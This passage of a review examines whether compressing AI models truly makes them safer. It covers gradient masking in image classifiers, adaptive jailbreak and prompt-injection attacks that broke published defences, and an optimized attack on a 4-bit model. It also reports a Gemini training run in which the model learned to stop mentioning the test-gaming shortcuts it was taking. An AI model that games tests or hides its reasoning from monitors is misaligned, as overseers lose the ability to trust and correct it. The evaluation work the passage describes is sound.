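Hasan and colleagues also tested the attack at four levels of sparsity, so it had several chances to produce a striking result. Four independent tests at the 0.05 threshold give at least one false alarm 18.5% of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125. If one of the four levels is the uncompressed model, there are only three comparisons and the threshold rises to 0.017. The reported p-value is above both thresholds.

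Zero successes in ten sounds like complete protection, but it is weak evidence about the true rate. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for the true rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attack fails in all ten tries, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%. An attack with a 25% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 straight failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. For large *n*, the limit after *n* straight failures is about 3/*n*.

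The optimized attack failed completely at 30% sparsity, a level at which the main test found the pruned model less safe than the original. Pruning could help against one kind of attack and hurt against another, but the attention measure peaked at 20%, so it doesn't explain why the best result came at 30%. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the attack was tested on only ten prompts.

### Seven more refusals in 5,720

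A larger comparison in the same study has the opposite problem, with plenty of prompts and almost no room to improve. With pruning, refusals rose from 5,699 to 5,706 out of 5,720, or from 99.63% to 99.76%. Failures fell by a third, from 21 to 14, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time.

A net change of seven verdicts is far too small to attribute to pruning, because verdicts can also change when the same model is run again. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes repeated runs in which the models always chose the most likely next word. In principle, every run should have given the same answers, but only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical. Computers process requests in batches, and a different batch changes the order of some additions and therefore the rounding. Once that changes a single word, the rest of the answer can diverge.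 The verdict of refusal or compliance flipped in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, which would be 57 to 246 flips on 5,720 prompts. Most flips in the repeated runs cancelled out, so the net change was smaller.

### What a convincing test needs

The first requirement is to repeat the test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category. Verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time at a common randomness setting and 7.8% at the least random one. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that, under optimized attacks on 100 prompts, the safety rate had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points across five random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. With ten prompts and a true success rate of 40%, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 15 points.

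Sampling a model's answers repeatedly does not capture all the randomness, because the compression itself can vary from run to run. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks of layers from four small models, then briefly retrained them and compared ways of retraining. Four improvements in mathematics looked significant after they allowed for the choice of test questions and the number of comparisons, but only one remained significant once they also allowed for random variation between training runs.

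Wanda involves no retraining, but its calibration sample can vary too. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) tests the abilities of models pruned with several kinds of calibration text and averages every result over eight random seeds. Safety claims need the same treatment, because otherwise a laboratory may credit pruning in general with an effect that comes from one sample of web pages.

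A convincing test also includes harmless requests. The main text of *Pruning for Protection* describes none for the pruned models, so those models might also have refused more harmless requests. The test should also report the refusal rates for unsafe and harmless requests separately. Dhoka and colleagues averaged the share of unsafe prompts that a model refused with the share of harmless ones that it answered. Before pruning, their Qwen model refused 97% of the unsafe prompts but also 51% of the harmless ones, for a combined score of 73%. After pruning and one form of retraining, it refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones, for a score of 72%. The score barely changed, even though the model now answered half of the unsafe prompts.

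A second judge, like the one Kadadekar used, guards against scoring errors. Hasan and colleagues used one judge, a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on 150 hand-labelled answers. It classified another 59 without error, but by the formula above, its error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The answers came from several versions of the models, so the limit for any one version is higher. If 20 came from the pruned Llama, for example, the limit for that model would be 14%. These limits are rough, because the researchers chose the examples to cover every category and template instead of drawing them at random.

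Judging errors that affect both models equally mostly cancel out in a comparison, but a judge that misclassifies one model's answers more often than the other's can distort the result. To check their automatic classifier, Dhoka and colleagues had one author label 240 answers without knowing which model had written them. The classifier agreed with 92% of those labels. The team also found and fixed a fault that had made the classifier miss refusals with a curly apostrophe, the same kind of error that Abbas and colleagues describe.

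### Does the gain appear in newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with the same tasks and templates. The closest check is in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), which measured five ordinary models before and after Wanda pruning as a baseline. Each model received 300 harmful questions and 1,500 harmless requests, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | 20% pruned | 50% pruned | Harmless requests refused: original | 20% pruned | 50% pruned |
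|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 9.3% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.7% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 4.1% |

At 20% sparsity, three models gave one or two fewer harmful answers out of 300, and Qwen gave five more. Converting the percentages into counts gives a total of 185 harmful answers out of 1,500 both before pruning and at 20% sparsity. At 50% sparsity the total was 291.

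Anyone who tested only OLMo could have reported that light pruning reduced harmful answers by almost a quarter, from nine to seven. A rise in refusals of harmless requests is also no sign of safety. Of the five models pruned heavily, to 50% sparsity, four refused more harmless requests and answered more harmful ones.

This experiment used plain questions, without the jailbreak templates of the 2024 experiment. Hasan and colleagues' explanation concerns how a model handles those templates, so plain questions don't test it. Four of the models also gave few harmful answers to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Mistral had plenty of room but hardly changed, as in 2024. The results are therefore evidence against a general benefit from light pruning, but it may still help against disguised requests.

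The same measurements show that a drop in harmful answers can come with a large loss of ability, which a test of ability can detect. Magnitude pruning, the simplest rule, removes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs. At 50% sparsity, it reduced Mistral's harmful answers from 43.7% to 33.3%, a larger gain than Hasan and colleagues reported, but Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 50.6% to 13.9%. Qwen and Llama also gave fewer harmful answers under this rule, and their accuracy on the mathematics test fell to zero.

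Removing whole blocks of layers seems worse for safety. In Dhoka and colleagues' four models, which had 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, the share of unsafe prompts refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. Like most of the earlier evidence, these results come from small models, so it is still unclear whether light pruning makes the leading laboratories' systems any safer.

### When a change alters the measure

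More prompts and seeds reduce noise, but they don't help if a change stops the measure from tracking the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, discuss a training accident at Google that had this effect. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. Google accidentally penalised shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning them.

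To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

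Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, judging by its solutions, 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would then have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the words would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and hiding four times as many.

Google also ran a comparable control in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

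Efficiency techniques could produce the same false appearance of a safety gain without any penalty. A model trained to reason in fewer words has less room to mention a shortcut, so it may mention shortcuts less often even if it takes them just as often. A laboratory that shortens a model's reasoning should therefore check the finished work for shortcuts before it treats fewer mentions as evidence of a safer model.

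## Why did compressed image classifiers look robust and then fail?

Compressed classifiers looked robust because compression had disabled the attacks researchers used to test them. Inputs that fooled the networks still existed, and better attacks found them. In the clearest accidental case, a network with one-bit weights and activations classified 78% of attacked images correctly. When Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled one quantity inside the attack, that figure fell to 0.01% (*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, 2022). Distillation and sparsity produced similar false gains.

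### How gradient attacks work

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most of the studies below used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) shows a photograph of a car that a network labels as a cat after a small alteration.

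Attackers usually find the alteration with a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the network's error would rise if that pixel became brighter. If the gradient is 0.4 for one pixel and −0.2 for another, the attack brightens the first and darkens the second. The fast gradient sign method does this once:

new image = image + *ε* × sign(gradient)

Here *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel, typically 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger because it takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Both methods fail if the gradient is zero for every pixel, because its sign is then also zero and the picture doesn't change.

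A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. In a transfer attack, which is one black-box method, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the target.

Researchers measure robustness as accuracy under attack, the share of attacked test images that a network still classifies correctly. For ordinary networks, this share is close to zero. In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, an uncompressed ResNet-18, a standard design, correctly classified 94.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but none under the PGD attack.

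### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues used distillation as a defence, not to reduce computation. Their student had the same design as its teacher, so running it took just as much computation.

Their method depends on a setting called temperature. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

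A higher temperature *T* brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 5 and 0 give 99.3% and 0.7% at *T* = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at *T* = 100. Papernot and colleagues trained a teacher at a high temperature, labelled the training images with its probabilities and trained the student on those labels at the same temperature. They then ran the student at *T* = 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested an attack that changes a few pixels so that the network assigns an image to a class the attacker chose. With distillation, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on photographs. Gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and the researchers gave this as the reason for the protection. They believed distillation had made the network less sensitive to small changes in the image.

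Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler explanation. Training divides the student's logits by *T*, so the student learns logits about *T* times larger to give confident answers. At *T* = 100, the average total size of the logits was 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. When the student then runs at *T* = 1, its logits are still that large but are no longer scaled down.

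Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one scores 5 points higher. The wrong class then has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067. The gradient of the error is proportional to this probability, so it is small but usable. If the lead is 500 points, the probability is about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The usual 32-bit format cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero and the attack has no gradient to follow. The reduction by a factor of 10³⁰ requires a lead only 69 points larger, because e⁶⁹ is about 10³⁰.

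Multiplying every logit by 100 increases the top class's lead but doesn't make the classifier harder to fool, because it also multiplies the effect of each pixel by 100. If a small change to the image used to cut a lead of 5 by 1, it now cuts a lead of 500 by 100, so five such changes still close the gap.

Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by *T* inside the attack, which brings a lead of 500 back to 5 and the probability back to 0.0067. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the network gives the same answers. With this correction and two other minor changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits against the distilled network, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, but Carlini and Wagner note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

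The original attack was also flawed because it measured each pixel's effect on the logits and gave every change equal weight. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability at practically zero, while lowering the leading logit from 10 to 0 can change the predicted class. Larger logits made the attack's choice of pixels worse. Carlini and Wagner advise investigating why an attack fails, since the reason may be superficial.

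### Binarized networks

A binarized network stores each weight as −1 or +1, which takes one bit instead of the usual 32. Some versions also binarize activations. Engineers developed these networks to fit small devices, and robustness was not a goal. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) proposed robustness as a "third benefit" after lower memory use and higher speed.

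The largest binarized digit classifier correctly classified 89% of the images altered by the one-step attack at its weakest setting and 78% at its strongest. The full-precision network correctly classified 74% and 17%.

But the same experiment included a binarized network with one addition, a small learned number that scaled down the signals in its hidden layers. It scored 73% and 16%, almost the same as the full-precision network. Its weights still had one bit each, so low precision alone could not explain the gain. Summing many values of −1 and +1 produces large signals, which can make the logits large too without the scaling number. Galloway and colleagues noticed the resemblance to defensive distillation and ran further tests on networks with the scaling number.

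Gupta and Ajanthan worked out the general case. Let *a* be the logits, and let the attacker multiply them by a positive number *β* before converting them into probabilities *p*. If *k* is the correct class, the error that the attack tries to raise is:

*L* = −ln *pₖ* = −*βaₖ* + ln Σ exp(*βaⱼ*)

The attacker needs the gradient of *L* with respect to the pixels, and the chain rule splits it into three factors:

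1. **Error signal.** Differentiating *L* with respect to the scaled logits gives *pₖ* − 1 for the correct class and *pⱼ* for each other class. In short, this is *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.
2. **Scale.** The scaled logits change *β* times as fast as the original ones.
3. **Jacobian.** This is a table, *J*, of how fast each logit changes with each pixel.

The result is:

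gradient = (*p* − *y*) × *β* × *J*

When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, *p* is almost equal to *y*, so the error signal is almost zero. The gradient then vanishes even if the network is still very sensitive to its pixels (large *J*). This is called gradient masking, where inputs that fool the network exist but the attack's gradients are useless for finding them.

The attacker can't just make *β* as small as possible, because *β* also multiplies the gradient. The numbers below are for two classes and a lead of 500.

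| *β* | Lead after scaling | Size of error signal | Error signal × *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.000067 |
| 0.0026 | 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.00056 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.000049 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Gupta and Ajanthan chose *β* automatically in two ways. In the first, they set it from the average strength of the Jacobian and then checked that the error signal was not too small. In the second, they searched for the value at which the gradient responds most to a change in the image. The table below gives the lower of the two resulting accuracies for CIFAR-10. VGG-16 is another standard network design. Adversarial training is a designed defence that involves training a network on adversarial examples until it learns to classify them correctly.

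| Network | Accuracy under ordinary PGD | Accuracy under rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, uncompressed | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-18, uncompressed, adversarially trained | 48.73% | 47.17% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights, adversarially trained (three methods) | 41–43% | 39–42% |

Repeating the ordinary attack was a poor substitute for repairing it. Twenty random restarts still left the fully binarized VGG-16 with 59.26%.

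The repaired attack erased the accidental robustness gain from binarization but left most of the gain from adversarial training, which was designed as a defence. The attack therefore does not defeat every defence. Binarization appears to have weakened adversarial training, since the binarized networks ended 5 to 8 points below the uncompressed one.

The false gain also depended on how engineers binarized the network. Full binarization gives poor accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so engineers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to the others. Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in these networks, and ordinary attacks succeeded completely.

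### Sparsity and rounding

Large logits are only one cause of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil gradients. The gradients can vanish or explode in a very deep computation, vary randomly from run to run, or be missing or wrong because the network contains a step without a useful derivative.

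Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. If a network rounds activations to one decimal place, 0.437 and 0.438 both become 0.4, so a tiny change in the input usually has no effect on the output. Athalye and colleagues run the network with its rounding in place but compute the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps.

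Stochastic activation pruning, a 2018 defence, randomly sets some activations to zero on every run and scales up the rest, which makes the gradients unreliable for an attacker. Its inventors tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and fixed a numerical fault caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at about half the usual limit on pixel changes and to 0% at the usual limit.

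Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately disrupted the gradients. Their networks keep only the *k* largest activations in each layer and set the others to zero. Suppose a layer produces 2.10, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10, and *k* is 2. The network keeps 2.10 and 0.80. If a small change in the picture raises 0.79 to 0.81, that activation replaces 0.80, and the next layer receives its input through a different set of weights. This causes a jump in the output that can't be predicted from the gradient.

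Xiao and colleagues reported that a network that kept a tenth of its activations had 13.1% accuracy under the strongest of their attacks, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. Combined with adversarial training, the method reached about 50%, compared with 43.6% for adversarial training alone.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the error around individual images had flat stretches separated by jumps. They smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% for classifiers trained without adversarial training and to 0.16% for those trained with it.

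Sparsity had therefore ruined a defence that worked without it. Adversarial training only teaches a network to resist the examples its training attack finds. The jumps made that attack fail, so the network trained on images that were hardly adversarial. The same happened with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this encoding from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone.

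Activation sparsity introduced for speed could unintentionally mask gradients in a similar way. A rule that zeroes activations below 0.05 also creates jumps, but they are small because it never removes a value larger than 0.05. The *k*-winners rule can remove much larger values.

Combining networks of different precision did not help much either. EMPIR, a defence from 2020, takes a majority vote among one full-precision network and two low-precision ones. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked that average with 100 steps of PGD, which reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

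### Can quantization give a real gain?

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) reports that ordinary quantization makes networks easier to fool. Under a one-step attack, the full-precision network classified 39.3% of images correctly. Quantizing its activations reduced this to 30.2% at 5 bits and 19.0% at 4 bits.

Their explanation is that rounding removes small disturbances but enlarges bigger ones. If a network rounds to whole numbers, changing 2.3 to 2.4 has no effect, because both become 2. Changing 2.3 to 2.6 gives 3, so a disturbance of 0.3 grows to 1. Attacks start with small changes to the image, but the layers amplify them. If each of 28 layers enlarged a disturbance by 20%, the disturbance would end up about 165 times larger.

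Lin and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that discourages layers from amplifying their inputs. If disturbances stay small throughout the network, rounding should remove more of them than it enlarges. The robustness gain therefore has a stated mechanism, unlike the gain in binarized networks.

The measured gain depends heavily on the attack. Under the one-step attack, the best quantized network with the penalty reached 51.8% accuracy, 12.5 points more than the ordinary full-precision network. A full-precision network with the same penalty reached 49.1%, so the penalty accounted for 9.8 of those points and quantization for only 2.7. Under PGD at the usual limit, accuracy rose only from 1% to 4%. With adversarial training as well, it rose from 44% to 50%.

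Lin and colleagues checked for masking with transfer attacks and saw no sign of it. But on CIFAR-10, adding the method to networks without adversarial training lowered their accuracy against transferred PGD examples from 64% to 50%. With adversarial training, accuracy against the same attack rose slightly.

Defensive Quantization's six-point gain with adversarial training is the most promising result, but it was measured against an attack of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues examined another defence that had 48% accuracy under a ten-step attack. Larger steps and 250 iterations reduced its accuracy to 10%. Defensive Quantization needs the same check, with an attack adjusted to its rounding, before anyone relies on the gain.

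Later tests of quantization without the penalty found no protection. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) tested networks quantized during training against attacks with and without gradients. It found severe gradient masking when the activations were also quantized. The paper did not test Defensive Quantization itself. It suggested combining networks of different precision as a defence, the approach that later failed in EMPIR.

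Bernhard and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between full-precision and quantized networks. A compressed model can therefore look robust when tested with attacks made for the uncompressed one. By contrast, *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a review of language models on small devices, claims that transferred attacks often work better on quantized models than on uncompressed ones.

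The number of bits probably explains part of this disagreement. An 8-bit quantized network is nearly a copy of the original. *AERIAL* (2026) reports tests of 8-bit networks that classify recordings of brain activity. One such network had 22.6% accuracy under direct attack and 22.8% under attacks built on its full-precision version, which also had 22.8% accuracy under direct attack. The 8-bit network showed neither a gain in robustness nor any sign of masking.

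### Which gains were accidental?

Researchers adapted most of these methods from efficiency techniques to serve as defences. Only binarization was designed purely for efficiency and later seemed to make networks more robust.

| Method | Original purpose | Result that suggested robustness | Result of a better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Defence | Attacks succeeded on 0.45% of digits | 96.4% |
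| Binarized VGG-16 | Efficiency | 78.01% accuracy under attack | 0.01% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Defence | Resisted a one-step attack | 0% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | Defence | 13.1% accuracy under attack | 0% |
| EMPIR | Defence | 13.5%, with larger image changes allowed | 1.5% |
| Defensive Quantization with adversarial training | Both | 50%, compared with 44% without it | Not attacked in the later tests above |

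The history therefore contains one clear example of an accidental gain and several similar cases in which the network was designed as a defence. Those cases are still relevant because rounding and sparsity affect gradients in the same way whatever the engineer's purpose. They also show that even people who built and tested a network as a defence could believe it was robust when the attack they tested it with was broken.

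To reduce the risk of picking only weak-looking defences, Athalye and colleagues examined nearly all the defences at a leading 2018 conference that claimed to resist white-box attackers, excluding those with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on spoiled gradients. The other two were adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy under attack at the usual perturbation limit, and a variant of it.

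### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- **A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.** The longer attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.** Lin and colleagues found this when they reproduced an earlier quantization defence based on the tanh function. Accuracy was 71.0% under a white-box attack but only 61.6% under a transfer attack.
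- **An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails.** Such an attack could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.**
- **Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.**

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, shows the third sign in a network with no defence. The network still had 16% accuracy when the attack could change every pixel to any value.

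Researchers can also mistake signs of a weak attack for evidence of robustness. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel by up to half the brightness range. Changes of that size can turn every picture the same plain grey, so an effective attack should have cut accuracy to 10% or less, the rate expected from random guessing. The defence's inventors instead took the decline in accuracy as evidence that the robustness was real. A repaired attack reduced accuracy at the usual limit on pixel changes from a reported 57% to under 5%.

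A network can pass some of the checks for gradient masking and still mask its gradients. Gupta and Ajanthan's binarized ResNet-18 passed the check on larger changes. It failed the check on black-box attacks, and it also failed the check on attack steps, because adding steps did not improve the attack. Someone who ran only the check on larger changes would have missed the problem.

Passing all five checks does not prove that a network is robust either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise inside a network. Its inventors had reported that it passed every check. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the noise raised a network's accuracy under PGD from 65.44% to 70.26%. When they averaged the gradients over 25 random draws, accuracy was 62.70%, lower than without the noise.

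Under ordinary PGD, all 16 tested combinations of network, noise and attack strength looked more robust than the network without noise, but they were less robust than it once the attack averaged its gradients. The five signs can therefore reveal a false gain, but a gain may still be false when none of them appear.

Standard collections of attacks can help more, but not reliably. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks that includes a gradient-free one and automatically checks whether the attacks have run long enough. Gupta and Ajanthan tried versions of two of its attacks on binarized ResNet-18 networks. With only the weights binarized, ordinary PGD left 26.98% accuracy, the gradient-free attack left 0.41% and the other left none, so either would have exposed the false gain. With activations binarized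 too, ordinary PGD left 8.57%, the gradient-free attack 21.45% and the other 6.32%. The rescaled attack left 0.03%, so the better of the two standard attacks had removed only about a quarter of the false gain.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic test can replace an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to the particular defence. They examined 13 defences from leading conferences. The inventors of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13, mostly with simpler attacks than the inventors had used.

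## Does the gain survive an attacker who knows about it?

A safety gain on a static test is weak evidence that a compressed model will resist attackers. Adaptive attacks have broken most of the designed defences that researchers tried them on, including some that a static attack never beat. Accidental gains need to be tested with adaptive attacks too, and the attacker must try equally hard against the compressed and uncompressed models, because the claim is that the compressed one is safer.

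### Designed defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. The inventors had reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

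The team used four kinds of attacker. The first follows gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second is a language model that proposes attacks and learns from rewards when they work. The third keeps a pool of candidate attacks and repeatedly has a language model vary the best ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team chose the attackers it thought most likely to work, so not every defence faced all four.

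The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an assistant office tasks and plants hidden instructions in its data. The static attack is one fixed template. The search attack could query the model up to 800 times per case. The last column leaves out cases where this attack never succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
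|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | Runs the assistant again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |
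| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard held up best, but with it the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

The other five defences did no better. The attacks raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore injections, from a reported 2% to 96%. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a protective prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both retrain the model. Attackers could switch the model to a different task about as well with Data Sentinel, a detector, as without it.

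A static test can hide differences as well as exaggerate them. The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 75% with PromptGuard and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini.

### What Google learned from Gemini

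Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) first tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

Shi and colleagues then optimized new attacks directly against Gemini 2.5. In a task where the attacker tries to steal a passport number through a calendar entry, the best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. The earlier 18% figure came from a mix of other tools, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Still, they write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at the first test.

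The training helped against some attacks. On the calendar task, the success rate of one attack that adds random-looking text fell from 98.6% to zero. On a similar email task, the best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%.

Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0. They attacked each one with text optimized against the undefended model, and then with text optimized while the defence was running. The table gives the best result from three attack methods.

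| Defence | Carried-over attacks | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for unlikely text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model checks its own answer | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
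| Classifier that sees only the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Fresh attacks succeeded more often than older ones against six defences and less often against two. A tester who ran only fresh attacks on the classifier that is given the untrusted text would have reported a 14.8% success rate, although older attacks succeeded 68.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gave the attack program a poor signal, much like gradient masking. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and judge each model by whichever succeeds more often.

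Three 2026 papers also support testing defences against adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time on a small Qwen model against defences that static attacks rarely beat, including PIGuard and MELON. In *AutoDojo*, PIGuard reduced the static attack's success rate to zero on every model, but automatically generated attacks got through most of the defences that had stopped the static one. *Revisiting JBShield* calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible claims about language model safety.

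### An attack aimed at a 4-bit model

All of those defences were deliberate. The closest test of a compressed model is *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), which searched for a single piece of text that would make a 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the uncompressed model refused them. The paper optimized the text on 24 requests and tested it on 426 others.

Without the text, the 4-bit model complied with 44.1% of the 426 requests and the uncompressed model with 35.9%. With the text, the figures were 46.2% and 32.6%. The gap grew from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the uncompressed model complied less often. A cruder judge that only looked for refusal phrases put the 4-bit model's compliance at 80%, but in many of those answers the model agreed to help and then produced little harmful content.

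Before the attack, the 4-bit model complied with 7 of the 24 requests used for optimization, and the uncompressed model complied with 8. After the attack, the 4-bit model complied with 11 and the uncompressed model with 5. The initial difference of one request is noise, but a tester who ran only those 24 requests, without the attack, would have recorded a safety gain.

The experiment doesn't show that the 4-bit model is easier to attack in general, because the attack was rewarded for making the two models behave differently, and Agnihotri and colleagues did not look for text with the opposite effect. They also attacked only one compressed version. Another 4-bit version, made with AWQ, complied with 11.0% of harmful requests in their static test, compared with 14.7% for the uncompressed model under the same judge. That small accidental gain remains untested against an attack.

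### A fair comparison

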